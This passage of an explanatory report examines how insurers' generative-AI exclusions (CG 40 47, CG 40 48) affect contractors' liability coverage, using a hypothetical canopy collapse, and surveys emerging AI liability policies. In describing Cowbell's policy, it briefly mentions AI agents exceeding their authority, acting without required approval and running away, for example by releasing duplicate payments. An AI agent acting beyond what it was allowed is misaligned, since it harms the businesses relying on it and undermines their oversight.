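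The insurer may not need the AI exclusion to deny coverage for the beam. Shumaker notes that using AI may trigger a policy's professional services exclusion, and many contractors' CGL policies have one for engineering work. The injured person could also sue both the contractor and the engineer. In *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, Saxe Doernberger & Vita expects AI-related suits to involve several defendants with different insurance programs. The contractor might then have no coverage for the collapse while the engineer's insurer pays the engineer's share, because only the contractor's policy had an AI exclusion.

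## What does an exclusion mean for a contractor?

Contractors mostly use AI for office work, where a mistake is more likely to cost money than to hurt anyone. CG 40 47 would therefore rarely affect their injury claims. The exclusion matters much more to a contractor that uses AI for drawings, calculations or safety plans. A mistake in one of these could leave the contractor paying for an entire accident, including losses it has promised to cover for the project's owner.

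### How many contractors use AI

ServiceTitan (2026), which sells software to contractors, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 leaders of commercial building firms. Of these leaders, 38% said AI had a measurable impact on their business, up from 17% in 2025. Their uses included cost estimation and budgeting (24%) and bid management (22%).

The 38% doesn't quite measure use, because a firm can use AI every day without seeing a measurable impact. ServiceTitan also gains if contractors think their competitors are adopting AI, but its other surveys found fairly low use. Only about 25% of 1,000 residential contractors were using AI, according to RoofersCoffeeShop's *ServiceTitan Report Finds 74% of Residential Contractors See AI as Key* (2026). In a study of more than 1,000 roofing companies, also covered by RoofersCoffeeShop, 79% were not using AI.

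For *AI for Contractors*, Dodge Construction Network surveyed 162 general contractors and 73 trade contractors online in September and October 2025. Across 13 project management tasks, an average of only 5% of contractors used AI for a given task. CMiC, another seller of construction software, sponsored the research. Every firm had annual revenue of at least $25 million, so the results are a poor guide to AI use by a local roofer or remodeler. They are also more than a year old, and use has probably grown since.

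Both surveys covered AI in general, including tools that may not meet ISO's definition of generative AI. A survey of workers covered generative AI specifically. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), 43.5% of people working in construction used it for work in the second quarter of 2026, up from 37.4% a year earlier. It was 51.4% in the first quarter, and such a large swing suggests the estimates are imprecise. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use among all US businesses at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026.

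Workers may report more use than firms because some use chatbots without telling anyone, so a contractor may use generative AI without its owner knowing. Erin Roberts, who leads the construction practice at the accounting firm EY, told Dodge that many construction companies have employees who downloaded ChatGPT and "are just doing stuff".

### Which uses could hurt someone

The table shows Dodge's figures alongside the most likely result of a mistake. Dodge asked people in company management about contracts, proposals and client messages, and asked people who manage projects the other questions.

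| Use of AI | Contractors using it, 2025 | What a mistake would usually cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing contracts | 28% | Financial loss, such as a penalty for missing a deadline |
| Evaluating new business and writing proposals | 25% | A lost or underpriced job; occasionally a defamation or copyright claim |
| Communicating with clients | 19% | A dispute; an injury if the message contains wrong safety information |
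| Measuring quantities (takeoffs) | 12% | Too much or too little material; an injury if the crew builds from a dangerous undercount |
| Managing schedules | 7% | Delay; an injury if people work under something that isn't yet secure |
| Assessing and monitoring safety risks | 4% | An injury if people rely on the tool and it misses a hazard |
| Producing drawings, specifications and calculations | Dodge did not ask | An injury or property damage if nobody catches the mistake |

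The most common uses are among the least dangerous. Chris McDermott, president of a commercial flooring company in New Jersey, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI takeoffs had removed "a ton of human error". If his software miscounts, the company will probably just order the wrong amount of flooring. Another contractor told the newspaper that AI did the measuring while his estimators still judged labor prices, logistics and risk themselves.

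Safety planning is different because an omission could kill someone. *AI-Powered Safety*, from the builders' association ABC of Wisconsin, suggests describing a task to an AI tool, which can then help identify the hazards, the applicable standards and ways to control the danger. Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) adds that construction companies are using AI to write site-specific safety briefings. Such a briefing might leave out the need to support the walls of a trench.

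The use of AI for drawings and calculations may be the greatest concern, but there is little data on it. Gallagher lists design support, modeling and AI-generated specifications among the tools many construction organizations already use, but gives no figures.

### A structural failure, with and without the exclusion

In Gallagher's example of a claim, AI helps produce a shop drawing, which shows in detail how a contractor will make and install part of a building. Project staff approve the drawing, and a mistake in it contributes to a structural failure. The following version uses invented figures.

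A contractor uses an AI tool to draft the shop drawing for a steel canopy over the entrance to a shopping center. The tool specifies bolts that are too small. The project's engineer approves the drawing, and the contractor's own employees make and install the canopy. Eighteen months after they finish, the canopy falls, injuring a shopper and crushing two parked cars.

The contractor has a CGL policy that pays up to $1 million plus defense costs, and a $5 million umbrella policy. In this example, the contractor is liable for the whole loss, the harm arose out of generative AI, and no other exclusion or deductible applies.

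| Cost | Amount | No AI exclusion | CG 40 48 on the CGL policy | CG 40 47 on the CGL policy and an equivalent on the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal defense | $200,000 | CGL insurer | CGL insurer | Contractor |
| Shopper's injury ($1.9 million) and damage to the cars ($100,000) | $2,000,000 | CGL insurer: $1 million; umbrella insurer: $1 million | CGL insurer: $1 million; umbrella insurer: $1 million | Contractor |
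| Replacing the canopy | $250,000 | Contractor | Contractor | Contractor |
| Redesign | $50,000 | Contractor | Contractor | Contractor |
| **Contractor's total** | | **$300,000** | **$300,000** | **$2,500,000** |

Even without an AI exclusion, the contractor pays to replace the canopy, because a CGL policy limits coverage for damage to the contractor's own work. According to the legal publisher LexisNexis, the exceptions to that limit have led to a lot of litigation. If a subcontractor had built the canopy, for example, the standard policy might have paid for the replacement.

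CG 40 48 makes no difference here because it leaves Coverage A unchanged. CG 40 47 and its umbrella equivalent cost the contractor an extra $2.2 million. If only the umbrella had an AI exclusion, the contractor would pay $1.3 million.

The real result could be less severe. The CGL insurer might pay for at least part of the defense if the shopper's complaint didn't mention AI, and the engineer who approved the drawing might owe a share of the damages. But if the contractor can't pay its share, the shopper may never receive the full $1.9 million.

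### What an E&O policy would add

Contractors that do design work can also buy professional liability (E&O) coverage. According to WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, a press release aimed at design firms, most of these policies still treat AI-assisted design like any other professional work. If the shopping center hired another engineer for the redesign and claimed the $50,000 from the contractor, an E&O policy would probably pay.

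Some E&O policies also cover injuries that result from a design mistake, while others exclude bodily injury. If the canopy contractor had a policy that covered such injuries, with a $1 million limit that included defense costs, its own share of the $2.5 million would fall to $1.5 million.

E&O coverage usually wouldn't pay to redo poor workmanship. It also wouldn't apply if the drawing was correct but a worker left out half the bolts, because that is a construction mistake rather than a design mistake.

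The E&O policy might have its own AI exclusion, like Berkley's or the one Haynes Boone found in an actual policy. Most E&O policies apply to claims made while the policy is in force, so an exclusion an insurer adds in 2027 could remove coverage for a drawing from 2025.

### Promises to owners and other contractors

Construction contracts usually require the contractor to carry certain insurance. Gallagher says most contracts don't mention AI exclusions and rely on long-standing assumptions about what a CGL policy covers. A contractor whose insurer adds CG 40 47 could therefore break its contract without realizing it.

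Whether a policy with the exclusion meets a contract's insurance requirements depends on the contract's wording. If the contract asks only for a CGL policy with a $1 million limit, a policy with CG 40 47 arguably qualifies. If it asks for coverage at least as broad as ISO's standard form, the policy probably doesn't qualify, because the endorsement removes coverage that the standard form provides. The owner might then seek damages from the contractor for failing to buy the promised insurance. On public projects, Gallagher warns that the exclusion could also affect whether a bid meets the owner's requirements.

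#### Additional insureds

An owner or general contractor often asks to be an "additional insured" on the policy of a firm that works for it. According to AGC (2023), a contractors' association, this lets the owner or general contractor use the other firm's coverage directly and ask its insurer for a defense. (The construction industry abbreviates "additional insured" to "AI", so a contract clause about "AI coverage" may have nothing to do with artificial intelligence.)

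An additional insured is generally subject to the policy's exclusions. If the injured shopper also sued the shopping center's owner, the contractor's insurer could use CG 40 47 to refuse the owner's claim too. The owner would then have to rely on its own insurance, and its insurer might try to recover the money from the contractor.

#### Certificates

The owner probably won't learn about the exclusion from a certificate of insurance, which normally lists the insurers, policies, dates and limits, but not every exclusion. The certificate also doesn't change what the policy covers.

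Anderson Kill's *Construction Faces Coverage Challenges* (2023) describes a case, unrelated to AI, that shows the danger of relying on a certificate of insurance. A contractor gave a construction manager a certificate as evidence that the manager was an additional insured. After a claim, the insurer refused to cover the manager, arguing that the policy required a direct contract between the two firms and that they didn't have one. The law firm Katten reports that a court read similar wording to require a written agreement between the policyholder and the party seeking coverage, and that a New York appeals court reinforced this approach in 2024. An owner checking for AI exclusions should ask for the endorsements to both the CGL and umbrella policies.

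#### Promises to indemnify

A contractor may also promise to indemnify the owner, meaning it will pay for claims against the owner that result from the contractor's work. LexisNexis explains that CGL policies exclude liability a business takes on by contract, but the exceptions are so broad that the policies normally cover these promises.

CG 40 47 can remove that insurance, but it doesn't cancel the promise. If the shopping center's owner spent $150,000 on its own lawyers and the promise included legal costs, the canopy contractor's total would rise from $2.5 million to $2.65 million.

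#### Subcontractors

Suppose instead that a general contractor hired a steel subcontractor, which used AI for the canopy drawing. The general contractor's coverage could depend on both firms' policies:

- If only the subcontractor's policy has CG 40 47, the general contractor loses the coverage it expected as an additional insured, but its own CGL policy can still pay.
- If only the general contractor's policy has CG 40 47, it may still have coverage as an additional insured on the subcontractor's policy.
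- If both policies have CG 40 47, the general contractor may have no coverage, even if it never used AI.

Gallagher suggests considering whether subcontracts should address AI exclusions. A general contractor could require subcontractors to say where they use AI, have a qualified person check the results, and carry policies without CG 40 47. Simply banning AI offers less protection, because the exclusion can still apply if a subcontractor ignores the ban.

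### Using AI to investigate accidents

According to Rosanes, the white paper by Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI warns that an insurer could deny a CGL claim if a company used AI to investigate an accident and the AI's output contributed to a worker's injury.

For example, suppose a worker falls when part of a scaffold moves. An AI tool reviews the photographs and witness statements and identifies a worn plank as the cause, so the contractor replaces the planks. The actual cause was a loose connection between the scaffold and the building. A month later, the scaffold moves again and injures another firm's employee.

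The insurer could argue that the second injury arose out of generative AI, because the wrong diagnosis left the danger in place. The contractor could reply that the loose connection caused both accidents and was there before anyone used AI. The insurer's argument is stronger if the contractor would have found the loose connection without the tool. The exclusion shouldn't affect coverage for the first accident, because the contractor used AI only afterwards.

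Haven Safety AI sells a tool of this kind and names construction among its first target industries. It benefits if companies believe they can use such tools safely with the right precautions. This interest has little bearing on the paper's description of CG 40 47, which readers can check against the form.

### What to ask for at renewal

A contractor should ask its broker for every proposed endorsement, including those for the umbrella policy, early enough to get other quotes. According to Rosanes, Trades Coverage noted that large construction companies have risk managers who watch insurers' filings, while smaller contractors depend on their brokers to do this.

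Application questions about AI also create a risk for contractors. If a contractor answers that it doesn't use AI, but its estimators use chatbots, the insurer may later challenge the coverage because the answer was false.

A contractor's simplest request is for the insurer to remove the exclusion. Haynes Boone says the result can depend on how important the customer is to the insurer, how aggressive the request is, and the relationships between the customer, the broker and the underwriter. It also says asking often does no harm. A small contractor may have little influence over its current insurer, but it can look for another that doesn't use the exclusion.

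If the insurer won't remove CG 40 47, the contractor can ask for CG 40 48 instead. In the canopy example, this would save the contractor $2.2 million, as long as the umbrella policy didn't have a broader exclusion. The insurer still wouldn't cover defamation and copyright claims over AI-generated content, but these concern most contractors much less than a structural collapse.

Another option, which Gallagher suggests exploring, is a "manuscript carve-back", custom wording that restores some of the excluded coverage. For example, an exception could apply when a qualified person checks and approves the AI's output before anyone builds from it. The wording should specify who is qualified and what counts as a check. Otherwise, the canopy contractor's insurer could argue that an engineer who missed such an obvious mistake hadn't really checked the drawing. In some states, the contractor would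 have to prove that the exception applied. A licensed insurer may also need to file the new wording with the state before using it.

A contractor can also ask the insurer to clarify the exclusion in writing, for example by confirming that a takeoff tool that only counts symbols is not generative AI. An endorsement is the safest form because it becomes part of the policy. An underwriter's email could help as evidence in a dispute, but it may not bind the insurer. An email from the contractor's broker usually helps less, because the broker generally can't change the policy.

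Some contractors may look for separate AI coverage, and others may consider giving up AI. But giving it up won't protect them from future claims over work they have already done with AI, and it could lead to accidents that AI would have prevented. Roberts, who advises companies on technology, predicts that relying on AI will cause far fewer mistakes than people already make in construction. Although this is only a prediction, a contractor should still compare the risk of losing coverage with the risk of working without AI.

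### What records of AI use could prove

Records can help either the contractor or its insurer. Suppose the canopy contractor kept every version of its shop drawing. If the AI's draft specified the correct bolts and someone on staff later changed them, the contractor could show that an employee made the mistake. If the AI's draft specified the small bolts, the insurer would have much of the evidence it needed to apply the exclusion.

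Records of the engineer's review could also matter, because they could show whether the engineer made a separate calculation or approved the drawing too quickly to have checked it.

A record that helps a contractor keep its coverage can also help the injured person win a claim against the contractor. Suppose an AI safety tool warned about a missing guardrail, the foreman ignored the warning, and a visitor fell. The visitor could use the warning to show that the contractor knew about the danger. The contractor could also use it with its insurer, to show that the injury came from the foreman's decision rather than from AI and that the exclusion therefore shouldn't apply.

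Construction claims can arrive years after a job ends, when the contractor may no longer subscribe to the software it used. Morgan Lewis advises organizations to find out where each generative AI tool stores its data and to include AI-generated documents in their rules for keeping records. For a contractor, this could mean saving prompts and AI drafts with the project files.

After an accident, employees should be careful about what they ask a chatbot. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* warns that using AI in a workplace dispute without a lawyer's involvement can create evidence that the other side may be able to obtain. Asking a chatbot whether the canopy drawing caused the collapse could do the same. Deleting the conversation isn't safe, because Reed Smith tells companies investigating accidents to preserve all notes, drafts and data, even when the findings are unfavorable.

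## Can a business buy back the excluded coverage?

As of early December 2026, a small contractor probably can't buy a separate policy that replaces everything CG 40 47 removes. HSB, a specialty insurer in the Munich Re group, has designed coverage for the same kinds of harm, but no insurer appears to have announced that it is offering that coverage to customers. Cowbell, which mainly sells cyber insurance, will start selling a policy on January 1, 2027 that may pay for injuries and property damage, but only as surplus lines coverage. Most contractors would do better to look for a CGL policy without the exclusion.

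### What the August article claimed

The line under Rosanes's August headline said there was "no admitted product to replace the coverage", but his article reported only that Trades Coverage had found no admitted standalone product (a policy sold on its own) for contractors that replaced it. If an admitted insurer sold AI coverage as an addition to another policy, or sold a standalone AI policy only to software companies, the line under the headline would be false but the finding in the article would still be true.

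Taken literally, the headline version was false, because an ordinary CGL policy from an admitted insurer may pay for an AI-related injury if it has no AI exclusion. Most business liability policies probably still have none, so a contractor whose insurer adds CG 40 47 may be able to switch to another insurer. The contractor would have to find a policy without the exclusion every year, though, because a canopy it designs with AI in 2026 might not fall until 2029.

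Rosanes didn't mention HSB, although his publication had interviewed an HSB executive about AI coverage four months earlier. HSB's product is the most serious challenge to the claim.

### HSB's coverage

HSB announced its AI liability insurance on March 18, 2026. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, the same three kinds of harm that CG 40 47 excludes. In one of HSB's examples, which is close to a contractor's work, an employee of an appliance retailer follows a chatbot's instructions for installing a dishwasher and causes a leak that does extensive water damage.

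HSB doesn't sell this coverage directly to businesses; other insurers add it to the policies they already sell. In March, HSB was still waiting for regulators to approve it. Timothy Zeilman, who oversees HSB's products, told Snape in *AI liability emerges as “the new cyber” for SMEs* that HSB would "ideally" work with insurers that adopt the AI exclusions and then want to give their customers some of the coverage back. A contractor can therefore get the coverage only if its insurer partners with HSB or it switches to one that does.

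#### Is anyone selling it?

Public information doesn't settle whether any state has approved the coverage or any partner offers it. Hartford Business Journal's *CT insurer rolls out AI liability coverage* repeated that approval was pending. Jones, in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, listed its availability as "All U.S. states", but the phrase more likely describes where HSB plans to offer it, because HSB had only "recently" introduced the product and approval in every state so soon would be remarkable. In December, HSB's product page still promoted the coverage as an answer to ISO's exclusions, but didn't name a partner, a state or a limit.

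Some states have probably accepted HSB's form by now. By December 5, 262 days had passed since the announcement, almost three times the 90 days that North Carolina has to review a commercial form, and some states don't require approval first. But this assumes that HSB or its partners filed soon after March. Even where a state has accepted the form, a partner must still decide to use it, set a price and add it to policies before businesses can buy the coverage.

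The headline claim could therefore have been wrong by August 25, when 160 days had passed. HSB's coverage doesn't contradict the narrower finding either way, because that coverage isn't standalone. A search of the same state filing systems that Trades Coverage used, this time for forms that add AI coverage instead of removing it, could settle the question.

#### How much it would restore

The limit may matter more to a contractor than the approval. According to Jones, HSB's partners have full authority to underwrite limits up to $100,000, which probably means they can issue that much coverage without asking HSB. Higher limits may be possible with HSB's agreement, but neither Jones nor HSB gives a maximum.

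In the canopy example, CG 40 47 and its umbrella equivalent left the contractor with a bill of $2.5 million, including $200,000 for its legal defense. HSB's coverage includes defense costs, but it is unclear whether they count toward the limit. If they do, $100,000 of coverage would reduce the bill to $2.4 million. If HSB pays them in addition to the limit, the bill would be $2.2 million. Without any AI exclusion, the contractor would have paid $300,000.

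Assuming the CGL policy has a $1 million limit, an insurer that attaches CG 40 47 and adds $100,000 of HSB coverage in effect cuts the contractor's limit for AI-related injuries by 90%. The HSB coverage could still pay for all of a smaller loss, such as a $40,000 floor if the dishwasher leak ruined it.

HSB's description also differs from the exclusion in whose use of AI counts. CG 40 47 can apply no matter who used the AI, while HSB describes its injury and property damage coverage as being for harm "due to the insured's use of AI". A general contractor whose engineer secretly used a chatbot could therefore lose its CGL coverage for the resulting harm and get nothing from HSB. HSB's policy form might cover more than its announcement describes.

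HSB's coverage is broader than the exclusion in another respect, because it applies to AI in general. HSB's examples include a cleaning robot that hits a customer and an AI-controlled air conditioning system that leaves a wet floor. Neither is clearly generative AI, so a CGL policy might pay for those injuries even with CG 40 47 attached. This overlap helps the insured business. If a CGL insurer refused a contractor's claim because it considered a takeoff tool to be generative AI, the contractor could use its HSB coverage without having to prove the CGL insurer wrong.

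HSB probably designed the product mainly for risks other than construction accidents. Its survey of 1,000 small and midsize businesses found that 74% used AI, most often for marketing (47%). Zeilman told Snape that he expected most early claims to involve non-physical harm, such as copyright infringement and defamation, with injuries and property damage developing more slowly. He also said that insurers could begin to model the size of losses, but that their frequency was highly uncertain. A low limit is a sensible way to start selling insurance under those conditions, even if it leaves a contractor to pay for most of a serious loss.

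### Cowbell's policy for 2027

Cowbell announced its AI liability policy in November. The policy is for small and medium-sized US businesses, and Cowbell will sell it through wholesale brokers on a non-admitted basis (Bacudo, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, 2026). It becomes available on January 1, 2027 (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). A contractor whose CGL policy renews that day could buy it at the same time, but no one can rely on it for an accident before then.

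The policy applies to an "AI Incident", which includes an AI tool exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, or producing "inaccurate or unsafe outputs". If someone then makes a claim against the business, the policy may pay for the defense and for covered damages, including those for bodily injury or property damage that results from reliance on AI output.

That description fits the canopy case well, because the contractor relied on the tool's wrong bolt size. But Cowbell says only what the coverage "may" include, and exclusions in the full policy could change the result. For example, an exclusion for professional services or construction defects would remove much of the coverage's value to a contractor.

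Cowbell designed its policy for a different customer. Its examples, as Bacudo describes them, involve AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. An accounts payable agent releases duplicate payments, a quoting agent gets stuck in a loop, and a bookkeeping agent files tax returns with outdated rates. Much of the policy covers the business's own losses, such as money sent to the wrong place or the usage charges from a runaway agent. A CGL policy would never have paid for these losses, so in that respect Cowbell's policy covers far more than the exclusions took away.

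A contractor might also struggle to qualify, or might pay more. Cowbell's underwriters consider how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls apply to them. A firm that uses Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT through a company account can connect that account to Cowbell's systems to help with this assessment. A contractor whose estimators use personal chatbot accounts would have little evidence of monitoring or controls to give the underwriters.

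Cowbell's announced terms don't include a limit or a price. The company already sells another surplus lines policy with AI coverage, Prime One, which has limits of up to $10 million. But Prime One is a cyber policy designed for organizations with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion.

### Other AI coverage

Some AI coverage is older than ISO's exclusions. Insure Your Agent, an online guide for small businesses, says the startup Armilla launched its AI policy in April 2025, three months before ISO published its forms. It says Armilla's limit has been $25 million since January 2026, which would be ample for the canopy. My Construction Expert, which republished a law firm's article on the subject, says Armilla introduced the policy in partnership with Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Insurers at Lloyd's can sell admitted coverage in only a few US jurisdictions, including Illinois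 and Kentucky, so elsewhere this is surplus lines coverage.

Armilla built its business on assessing how well AI systems perform. That approach suits a company that runs its own AI system and can let an outsider test it, but a roofer who subscribes to a chatbot has no system to submit for testing. It is unclear whether Armilla's policy pays for bodily injury.

The startup Testudo sells insurance against lawsuits over generative AI and also collects data on those lawsuits. Mayflower and the insurer Hadron introduced AI coverage together in June 2026. It is unclear whether either product would cover an injury on a building site.

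In November 2025, Counterpart, a Los Angeles company that insures small businesses, expanded the AI coverage in its miscellaneous professional liability and allied health policies (O'Donnell, 2025, *Counterpart Expands AI Coverage in Liability Products*). The first insures firms such as consultants against claims over their advice, and the second insures health workers such as physical therapists. Neither is general liability insurance, so neither would obviously cover the canopy claim.

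In September, the insurer Beazley confirmed that its cyber and technology E&O policies expressly cover AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). The same article reported that another insurer, CFC, had added AI coverage to its policies for financial institutions. A week later, Insurance Journal reported that Beazley had new cyber endorsements for risks from a business's own use of AI. Cyber policies generally exclude bodily injury and physical damage to property, on the assumption that a CGL policy covers them. A contractor with a cyber policy and a CGL policy that includes CG 40 47 could therefore have no coverage under either policy for a bodily injury arising from generative AI.

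Insurance Business reported in October that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, had raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad decisions and back the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor's service is also for companies that run AI agents, not for a builder who asks a chatbot about joists.

The table shows how far each product could help a small contractor that has lost coverage for AI-related injuries.

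| Product | Admitted? | Pays for bodily injury and property damage? | Who can buy it | Limit | Could a small contractor use it in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSB | Planned as part of partner insurers' policies; approvals unclear | Yes, from the insured's own use of AI | Customers of partner insurers | Partners can issue up to $100,000; maximum unclear | Only if its insurer is a partner; partners unclear |
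| Cowbell | No | It may, if someone relied on AI output or an AI tool acted on its own | Small and medium-sized businesses using AI agents | Unclear | No; sales start January 1, 2027 |
| Armilla | No, in nearly all states | Unclear | Probably companies that run AI systems | Up to $25 million | Unlikely |
| Testudo | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mayflower and Hadron | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
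| Counterpart | Unclear | Unclear; part of professional liability policies | Professional and allied health firms | Unclear | Unlikely, for a construction accident |
| Beazley | Unclear | Probably not | Buyers of its cyber and technology E&O policies | Unclear | Unlikely, for a construction accident |

None of these is clearly an admitted standalone policy for contractors, so Rosanes's August finding probably still held in December. Testudo and Mayflower are the main reasons for doubt. His statement that a replacement market for contractors "does not yet exist" is becoming less accurate, since Cowbell will soon sell small businesses a standalone policy that names both injury and property damage.

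The wider market is also growing, but from a low base. In April, Jones Day (2026) wrote that insurance expressly covering AI was only beginning to appear, in technology E&O, cyber and some standalone policies. According to Snape (2026), dedicated AI policies were becoming more common by October, but much of the risk was still spread across cyber, E&O, D&O and traditional liability insurance. Erin Kenneally, the AI insurance specialist, told Hinton in November that most companies hadn't bought an AI-specific policy.

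### Fitting a separate AI policy to a CGL policy

Even a policy with a high limit could leave gaps if its terms don't match the CGL policy's. The worst case for a contractor is that both insurers refuse the same claim. After the canopy falls, the CGL insurer might say the injury arose out of the AI's wrong bolt size. The AI insurer might say the real cause was the engineer's careless approval, and that its policy covers AI mistakes rather than human ones. The contractor could then have to sue one or both insurers.

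An advantage of HSB's approach is that buying both coverages from one insurer should reduce the danger, though it might not remove it. Jones reported that HSB handles all AI liability claims itself, so different companies would probably handle the two halves of the dispute.

Timing can also cause a gap. Unlike an occurrence-based CGL policy, many policies for new risks cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and often only if the mistake happened after a stated date. Suppose a contractor used AI for a drawing in 2025, received CG 40 47 in 2026, and in 2027 bought an AI policy that excludes mistakes made before January 1, 2027. If the structure fails that summer, the CGL exclusion applies and the AI policy doesn't cover the 2025 mistake. The contractor should ask for coverage of past work before buying and expect to keep renewing the policy for years after finishing a job.

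A contractor's clients may also need coverage under the new AI policy. An owner that is an additional insured on the contractor's CGL policy doesn't automatically have the same status on a separate AI policy. An umbrella policy doesn't automatically pay above the AI policy either. The umbrella insurer would have to agree to list the AI policy as an underlying policy, and the umbrella's own AI exclusion could still apply.

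### What a contractor gives up with surplus lines coverage

The buyer mainly loses the guaranty fund's protection, which many states cap at $300,000 for a liability claim. That would cover a small but valuable part of the canopy's $2 million in damages. The protection matters only if the insurer fails, so a financially strong surplus lines insurer can be safer than a weak admitted one. Lloyd's also keeps a central fund that can pay policyholders if one of its members can't.

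Regulators generally haven't reviewed the wording either. This probably matters less to the contractor than it seems, since regulators have refused very few AI exclusions in the admitted market. But two surplus lines AI policies with similar names can have quite different terms, and there is no standard ISO text for a broker to compare them with, so someone has to read the whole policy.

Customers who buy surplus lines coverage also usually pay a state tax on top of the premium. In Texas the rate is 4.85%, so a policy with a $3,000 premium would cost about $146 more. A wholesale broker may charge a fee too. Small accounts can be slow to place. Cowbell says surplus lines quotes typically take days or weeks, though it was promoting an AI system that it says can produce some in minutes. A contractor that first sees the exclusion a few days before renewal might not get a quote in time.

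Some construction contracts require insurance from admitted insurers, or from insurers with a minimum financial rating. A contractor who buys a surplus lines AI policy to meet such a contract's coverage requirements could breach its requirements for insurers.

HSB's status also matters to brokers in states such as California, where they must check the admitted market before turning to a non-admitted insurer. That check is easy if no admitted insurer sells AI coverage. Once HSB's partners sell it widely, a broker may have to explain why the customer needs a non-admitted policy instead. One good reason would be that the customer needs a limit higher than $100,000.

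### The comparison with cyber insurance

Rosanes called the lack of a replacement the "structural difference" between the AI exclusions and earlier ones. He wrote that when ISO dealt with cyber risk in CGL policies, businesses could buy standalone cyber insurance instead.

The dates support him. AIG sold an early internet security policy in 1997. In 2001, ISO revised the CGL form to specify that electronic data is not tangible property, which made it harder to claim for lost data as property damage. It added an exclusion for data losses in 2004. In 2014, about 17 years after businesses could first buy cyber policies, it introduced separate endorsements that excluded liability for data breaches. ISO also offered an endorsement in 2004 that let insurers restore some of the data coverage within the CGL policy. None of its three general liability forms for AI lets insurers restore coverage this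 way.

But Rosanes counted any standalone policy for cyber, while for AI he counted only admitted standalone policies for contractors. Some standalone AI insurance, such as Armilla's policy, also existed before ISO's exclusions. A fairer comparison is the time insurers had to develop their products. Cyber insurers had many years before the 2014 exclusions, while AI insurers had a few months. Fenwick similarly describes a shorter timeline for AI than for cyber, and a more fragmented market.

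Many businesses didn't buy cyber insurance even when it was available. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that 26% of the broker Marsh's clients had cyber coverage in 2016, two years after the data breach exclusions, and 47% had it in 2020. Marsh's clients tend to be larger than a local contractor, so the share among small firms was probably lower. Some businesses hadn't understood that they needed cyber coverage. As recently as July 2026, Karg (2026) wrote in *In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?* about businesses that had for years made hopeful assumptions about what their general liability policies covered.

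Small firms can now get cyber insurance much more easily. Cowbell sells an admitted standalone cyber policy to businesses with revenue of up to $100 million, according to Insurer Brain, an insurance wiki. It is starting its AI policy in surplus lines, where it can change the wording and price without waiting for regulators. If AI insurance develops as cyber insurance did, admitted versions may follow once insurers have seen enough claims. Zeilman compared AI's position in 2026 to that of cyber "15 or 20 years ago", and at the same pace a small contractor could wait a long time for an admitted AI policy.

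The comparison with cyber insurance is weakest on bodily injury, which matters most to contractors. ISO's 2004 data exclusion applied to lost and damaged data, and one version of its 2014 endorsement expressly preserved some bodily injury coverage. Cyber insurers therefore mostly had to replace coverage for costs such as notifying customers and defending privacy suits, and rarely had to pay for physical injuries. CG 40 47 removes coverage for bodily injury itself, so an AI insurer that wants to replace it has to take on losses of $1 million or more from a single accident, with almost no claims history for setting the price.

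Many small businesses first got cyber coverage as a low-limit addition to a package policy, not as a separate policy. HSB is taking the same approach with AI. If it succeeds, thousands of small firms could have some AI coverage even if the August finding about standalone products still held. Because the limits would be low, a contractor whose canopy fell would still have to pay most of the bill.

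## Why are insurers excluding generative AI, and what could follow?

Insurers exclude generative AI mainly because they don't know how often it will cause losses and because they fear that one fault in a popular model could cause thousands of losses at once. Both reasons are somewhat persuasive, but the lawsuits so far give little support for excluding bodily injury and property damage, as CG 40 47 does. Predictions about the wider effects conflict. Exclusions could slow the use of AI, make businesses more careful with it, or leave injured people without compensation.

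### Too few past losses to set a price

Insurers normally set prices from past claims. They have decades of records on how often roofers injure passers-by, but nothing similar for AI. In February 2026, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re said that CGL insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", as quoted by CSIS. *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026) reports that Lockton Re wrote its report with Armilla, which sells AI insurance. But the Lloyd's Market Association found the same problem in a 2025 survey of 144 market participants. It cautioned that most answers reflected opinions rather than data, and that insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI.

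Insurers sometimes judge a new risk by the Berliner criteria, nine conditions that make a risk suitable for private insurance. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and rated three red, five yellow and one green. CSIS lists the three red criteria twice, and the lists differ. Both include the maximum possible loss and insurers' lack of information about their customers, but the third criterion is how often losses occur in the summary and the average size of losses in the main discussion.

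To show that AI losses have no typical size, CSIS cites cases ranging from a chatbot's mistake that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Neither involved a physical injury, which matters for contractors because insurers can estimate the cost of an injury from claims they have already paid. If a canopy falls on someone, the medical bills don't depend on whether AI chose the bolts. But insurers can't yet estimate how often AI will cause or prevent such accidents.

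Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re told Global Reinsurance that nobody can meaningfully price a model that nobody can independently evaluate. That is a serious problem for an insurer of AI developers, but less serious for a contractor's CGL insurer, which sets its price mainly by the type and amount of work and has never tested each carpenter's skill.

Insurers also have few standard precautions to ask for. Erin Kenneally, the AI insurance specialist, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents, mostly from April 2025 to March 2026. According to Hinton, no standard cybersecurity control would have helped in 92% of them. Publicly reported incidents aren't a representative sample, though. And on a building job, the obvious precaution is to have a qualified engineer check the calculation.

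### Why 1,000 losses together are harder to insure

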